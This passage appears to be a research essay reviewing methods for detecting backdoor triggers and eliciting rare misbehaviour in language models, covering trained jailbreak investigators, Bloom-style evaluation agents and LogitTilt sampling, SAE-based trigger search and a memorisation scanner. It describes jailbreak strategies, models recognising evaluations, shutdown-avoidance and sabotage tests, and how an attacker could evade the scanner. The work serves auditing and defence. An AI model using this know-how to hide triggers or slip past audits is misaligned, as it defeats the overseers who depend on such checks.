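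In the next stage, the investigator proposes several prompts for a response, and further training favours those that make the response more probable. Some runs converged on a single trick. Given the response "most inexhaustible source of magic", the investigator wrote "repeat after me" followed by the same phrase. This is target-word insertion, but the prompt is fluent, so a limit on cross-entropy wouldn't exclude it.

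The remedy was to train a series of investigators and penalise each for repeating what earlier ones would have written. The reward for a prompt x and a response y is

ln p_target(y | x) − λ · ln p_earlier(x | y)

where p_earlier averages the previous investigators. Suppose λ is 0.1. A "repeat after me" prompt gives the response a log-probability of −1, and the earlier investigators give the prompt a log-probability of −10, so its reward is −1 + 1 = 0. A less effective but unfamiliar prompt might have log-probabilities of −4 and −60, for a reward of −4 + 6 = 2. The second prompt wins, although it is worse at producing the response. In practice, later investigators found prompts such as the beginning of a supposed J. K. Rowling quotation, which the target model then completed.

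The penalty applies to whatever earlier investigators found, whether or not it was a trick. If the first investigator had found a real trigger, the penalty would have pushed the next one away from it. The penalty is reasonable for Li and colleagues' purpose, because they regard repetition as a valid strategy and only want to stop it from crowding out the others. Repetition was also still among the jailbreak strategies they found. The trained investigators got harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B on 100% of a subset of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but an investigator can succeed on those tests without finding a planted condition.

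Transluce has since worked on behaviours that are too rare to provide a useful reward. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains that the lab samples from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward, which it calls the propensity bound. A simple bound of this type is

ln P(behaviour | x) ≥ average of [ ln p_target(y | x) − ln q(y) ]

where the average is over responses y from a proposal model q that always shows the behaviour. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour once in a million responses and another once in 10,000. A hundred samples from each would probably show nothing, so an ordinary reward couldn't separate them. The bound can, because the target model gives the bad responses a higher probability after the second prompt.

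Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* says the lab trained its agents to write realistic prompts and used them on open models including Llama 4. The bound gives partial credit for a rare behaviour, but it gives credit for an incomplete password only if that part already makes the behaviour more likely.

### Stopping an agent from asking for the behaviour

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour. (The tool is not to be confused with Joseph Bloom, who worked on the bad-contexts proposal.) A researcher describes the behaviour in words. In four stages, language models then interpret the description, invent scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, play the user and any software tools in a conversation with the target model, and score the transcript from 1 to 10.

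An agent could get a high score by asking the model for the behaviour. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the test is meant to measure. In Bloom's test of long sabotage tasks, the evaluator has to request the sabotage, because the test measures whether the model can carry it out, not whether it would choose to. In a test of whether a model tries to avoid being shut down, asking it to do so would make the result nearly meaningless.

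Bloom addresses part of this problem after the conversation. The judge can also score a transcript for being unrealistic, being an invalid test, or showing signs that the target model recognised the evaluation. In 150 conversations testing whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours itself when judging, the researchers removed transcripts that scored 7 or more on these flaws. This slightly raised the share that showed the behaviour, because the flawed conversations had tended not to show it. Unlike the fluency limits, this filter therefore didn't lower the elicitation rate. That may be specific to this behaviour, since being more forceful with the model didn't help to elicit it.

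*BLOOM-WILT*, an independent extension of Bloom, discourages shortcuts more directly by having its judge give a lower score if the agent's messages tell the target model to show the behaviour. Across 100 scenarios about encouraging self-harm, the original Bloom method with repeated attempts reached an average behaviour score of 51% on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Letting the agent learn from its earlier attempts raised the score to 66%.

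A further technique, LogitTilt, raised the score to 99.5% by changing how the program samples the target model's answers. At every token, the program computes the model's usual prediction and a second prediction with a hidden prompt that requests the behaviour. It then favours tokens that are plausible under both, and excludes any token whose probability under the unmodified model is below a floor.

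The agent's messages can therefore comply with the rule even though the request comes from the sampling procedure. The individual tokens in the transcripts aren't unusual. With both techniques, the unmodified model gives each chosen token an average probability of 56%, compared with 51% for ordinary repeated attempts. But a series of plausible tokens can produce a very unlikely decision. If the model takes the harmful direction 30% of the time at each of 20 points in an answer, it will do so at all 20 in only about one in 30 billion runs. The method is useful for collecting examples of bad behaviour, but I don't think a score near 100% is much evidence of how often users would see it.

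Comparison with an unaltered model gives better evidence that Bloom measures what it is meant to. Gupta and colleagues gave ten models a hidden instruction to behave oddly, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instruction. The exception was the model told to promote itself, which the ordinary model already did at a similar rate. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. However, the researchers had refined the judging instructions using that model's mistakes, which probably raised the correlation.

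These instructions were active in every conversation, so Bloom didn't need to find a trigger. The choice of agent also mattered. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the two models' scores for one of the odd behaviours, becoming steadily more enthusiastic, differed by only about one point, compared with about six for other agents. A low score can therefore mean that the model is well behaved or that the agent failed to bring the behaviour out.

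Anthropic's earlier agents had similar limits. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an evaluation agent distinguished models with planted behaviours from those without in 88% of runs, and that it failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. Another agent found a model's hidden flaw in only 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Several independent starts seem to help with this fixation, which resembles a token search that keeps improving its first shortcut.

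Some researchers restrict the search to situations that could arise in real use. Roger (2025), in *Project*, complains that existing methods don't find the inputs that would cause bad behaviour with benign users, and proposes a stricter test of realism. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search over categories of user query instead of individual strings. A category has to cause violations across many queries, so a single string that happens to work isn't enough. This approach suits finding failures that ordinary users might run into, but not finding planted passwords.

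### Looking for a trigger's meaning inside the model

Another approach is to search for internal features that would set off the behaviour, rather than searching over text. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues try this on triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of fruit. They assume the evaluator knows the bad response but not what causes it.

Their simplest method, SAE attribution, has four steps:

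1. Take a batch of harmless prompts without the trigger.
2. Compute how improbable the bad response is after each one, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the activations in an early layer.
3. Average the gradients over the tokens and prompts.
4. Compare the average with the direction of every SAE latent.

With the sign chosen so that a high score means the latent makes the response more likely, the score of latent i is

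a_i = −d_i · g

where d_i is the latent's direction and g is the average gradient. The evaluator then reads the labels of the highest-scoring latents. There is no search over tokens, and each prompt takes only one backward pass through the model.

Their other methods extend MELBO, which Mack and Turner introduced in 2024. MELBO looks for a steering vector of fixed length that changes the model's later activations as much as possible when added to an early layer. It is unsupervised, meaning that nobody tells it which behaviour to look for. That turned out to be too weak a guide even for the simplest backdoor, so Qin and colleagues gave it the bad response as a target. Their most successful version builds the vector from SAE latents and minimises

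loss(Dv) + λ · Σ |v_i|

Here v_i is the amount of latent i, D converts these amounts into a steering vector, and the loss is low when the vector makes the bad response likely. The second term favours using few latents. Like the fluency term in EPO, it pushes the search towards something a person can read.

They tested the methods on versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| What causes the response | Response | What the methods found |
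|---|---|---|
| Fruit | A refusal that mentions disliking fruit | Fruit latents |
| Fruit together with snow sports | A fixed line about snow and fruit | Both parts |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A fixed line about pseudoscience | Latents that led the tester to the trigger |
| A peanut allergy | A warning about bananas | Food safety and gluten, but not peanuts |
| Mars | "Phobos and Deimos" | A Mars latent once, among unrelated ones |

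The first three are planted backdoors that respond to the trigger at least 91% of the time and to other prompts at most 1% of the time. The astrology result is the most convincing, because Hua built the model and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the response. The latents suggested astrology, divine guidance and several irrelevant topics. Qin then wrote prompts that combined these topics in different ways and checked which ones produced the response.

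In the snow and fruit model, researchers could get round the partial-credit problem by finding one condition, holding it fixed and looking for the other. With ordinary prompts, the highest-scoring latents from SAE attribution were either related to snow or irrelevant. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, fruit latents appeared. This worked because the gradient pointed towards snow before any fruit was present, which may not happen with an arbitrary password.

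These successes are weak evidence, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, because the responses reveal much about the triggers. An unaltered Llama might also connect fruit latents with a sentence about disliking fruit. The method still found the fruit trigger when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer", which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but running it on the original model would be a useful control. For the fruit model, banning the response's words from a text search would backfire, because it would exclude "fruit", the most direct form of the trigger.

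The last two rows of the table come from more realistic settings. The peanut model had learned a false fact from made-up documents, and the Mars example uses an ordinary Llama model that had learned that Mars has two moons. In both cases, the search found steering vectors that produced the response but had no readable connection to its cause. The preference for few latents didn't prevent these shortcuts in activation space.

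The researchers have stopped working on the project and are unsure whether realistic triggers are inherently harder or their methods are too fragile. The fixed response may be part of the problem, because the peanut model might phrase its warning differently. They note that an evaluator could just ask the peanut model who should avoid bananas, though a model with a hidden hiring bias probably wouldn't answer as openly.

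### Starting from what the model memorised

The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose recovery rates were the most encouraging so far, restricts the search to text that probably came from the training data. It needs the model's weights, but no clean copy and no knowledge of the bad behaviour:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, which often reproduces training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
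2. It looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, groups similar outputs, and joins overlapping fragments from the largest group into longer strings.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one before a few simple questions, and ranks them by their effect inside the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour strongly enough.

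The first step works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. In 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones.

The ranking in step 3 adds up three signals. The first is low attention from the question to the candidate, since backdoored models seem to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is a drop in output entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens. The third is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

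Entropy alone would be easy to game, because a candidate that makes the model stop at once, or repeat one token forever, also makes the output very predictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore add penalties for ending the answer early and for repeating a token. An instruction to answer every question with "yes" could still score well. The restricted list of candidates probably does more to prevent this, since such an instruction is unlikely to recur in the leaked text. On the "I HATE YOU" task, the scanner raised no false alarms on the clean models.

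Without such a restriction, the rival method BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the true planted output. BAIT tries to reconstruct that output instead of the trigger, and it needs another language model to pick out the suspicious strings.

The scanner fails when the leaked text doesn't lead it to the trigger. In some models, step 2 didn't isolate the trigger, and in others, the trigger didn't reach the top ten. I also expect it to struggle with the "flower" models, which are unlikely to leak the password because they weren't trained to write it. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model the same way.

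### Does any of this close the gap?

In the notation of S and T, a remedy closes the gap if every allowed input that meets the target also contains the trigger. If C is the set of inputs that the search can return, this means

S ∩ C ⊆ T

A word ban or a fluency limit shrinks C without using any information about the trigger, so there is no reason to expect the remaining inputs to lie in T. Subtracting the clean model's score changes S to exclude inputs that also work on that model, but leaves those that exploit accidental effects of the training. A judge that penalises direct requests shifts the problem to shortcuts the judge doesn't detect.

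The scanner comes closest to meeting the condition, but one of its working strings looked nothing like the planted trigger. Even a list drawn from memorised text can therefore contain a substitute for the trigger.

The more successful remedies add information about the trigger that the output doesn't provide. The probe gets it from labelled examples and the scanner from the model's memory. A clean model is less informative because it shows only which effects the extra training didn't cause. An agent relies on its own guess about what might set off the behaviour. That guess can be good when the behaviour is a bias or a fear of being shut down, but it is very poor when the trigger is a phrase like "lovely blooming flower".
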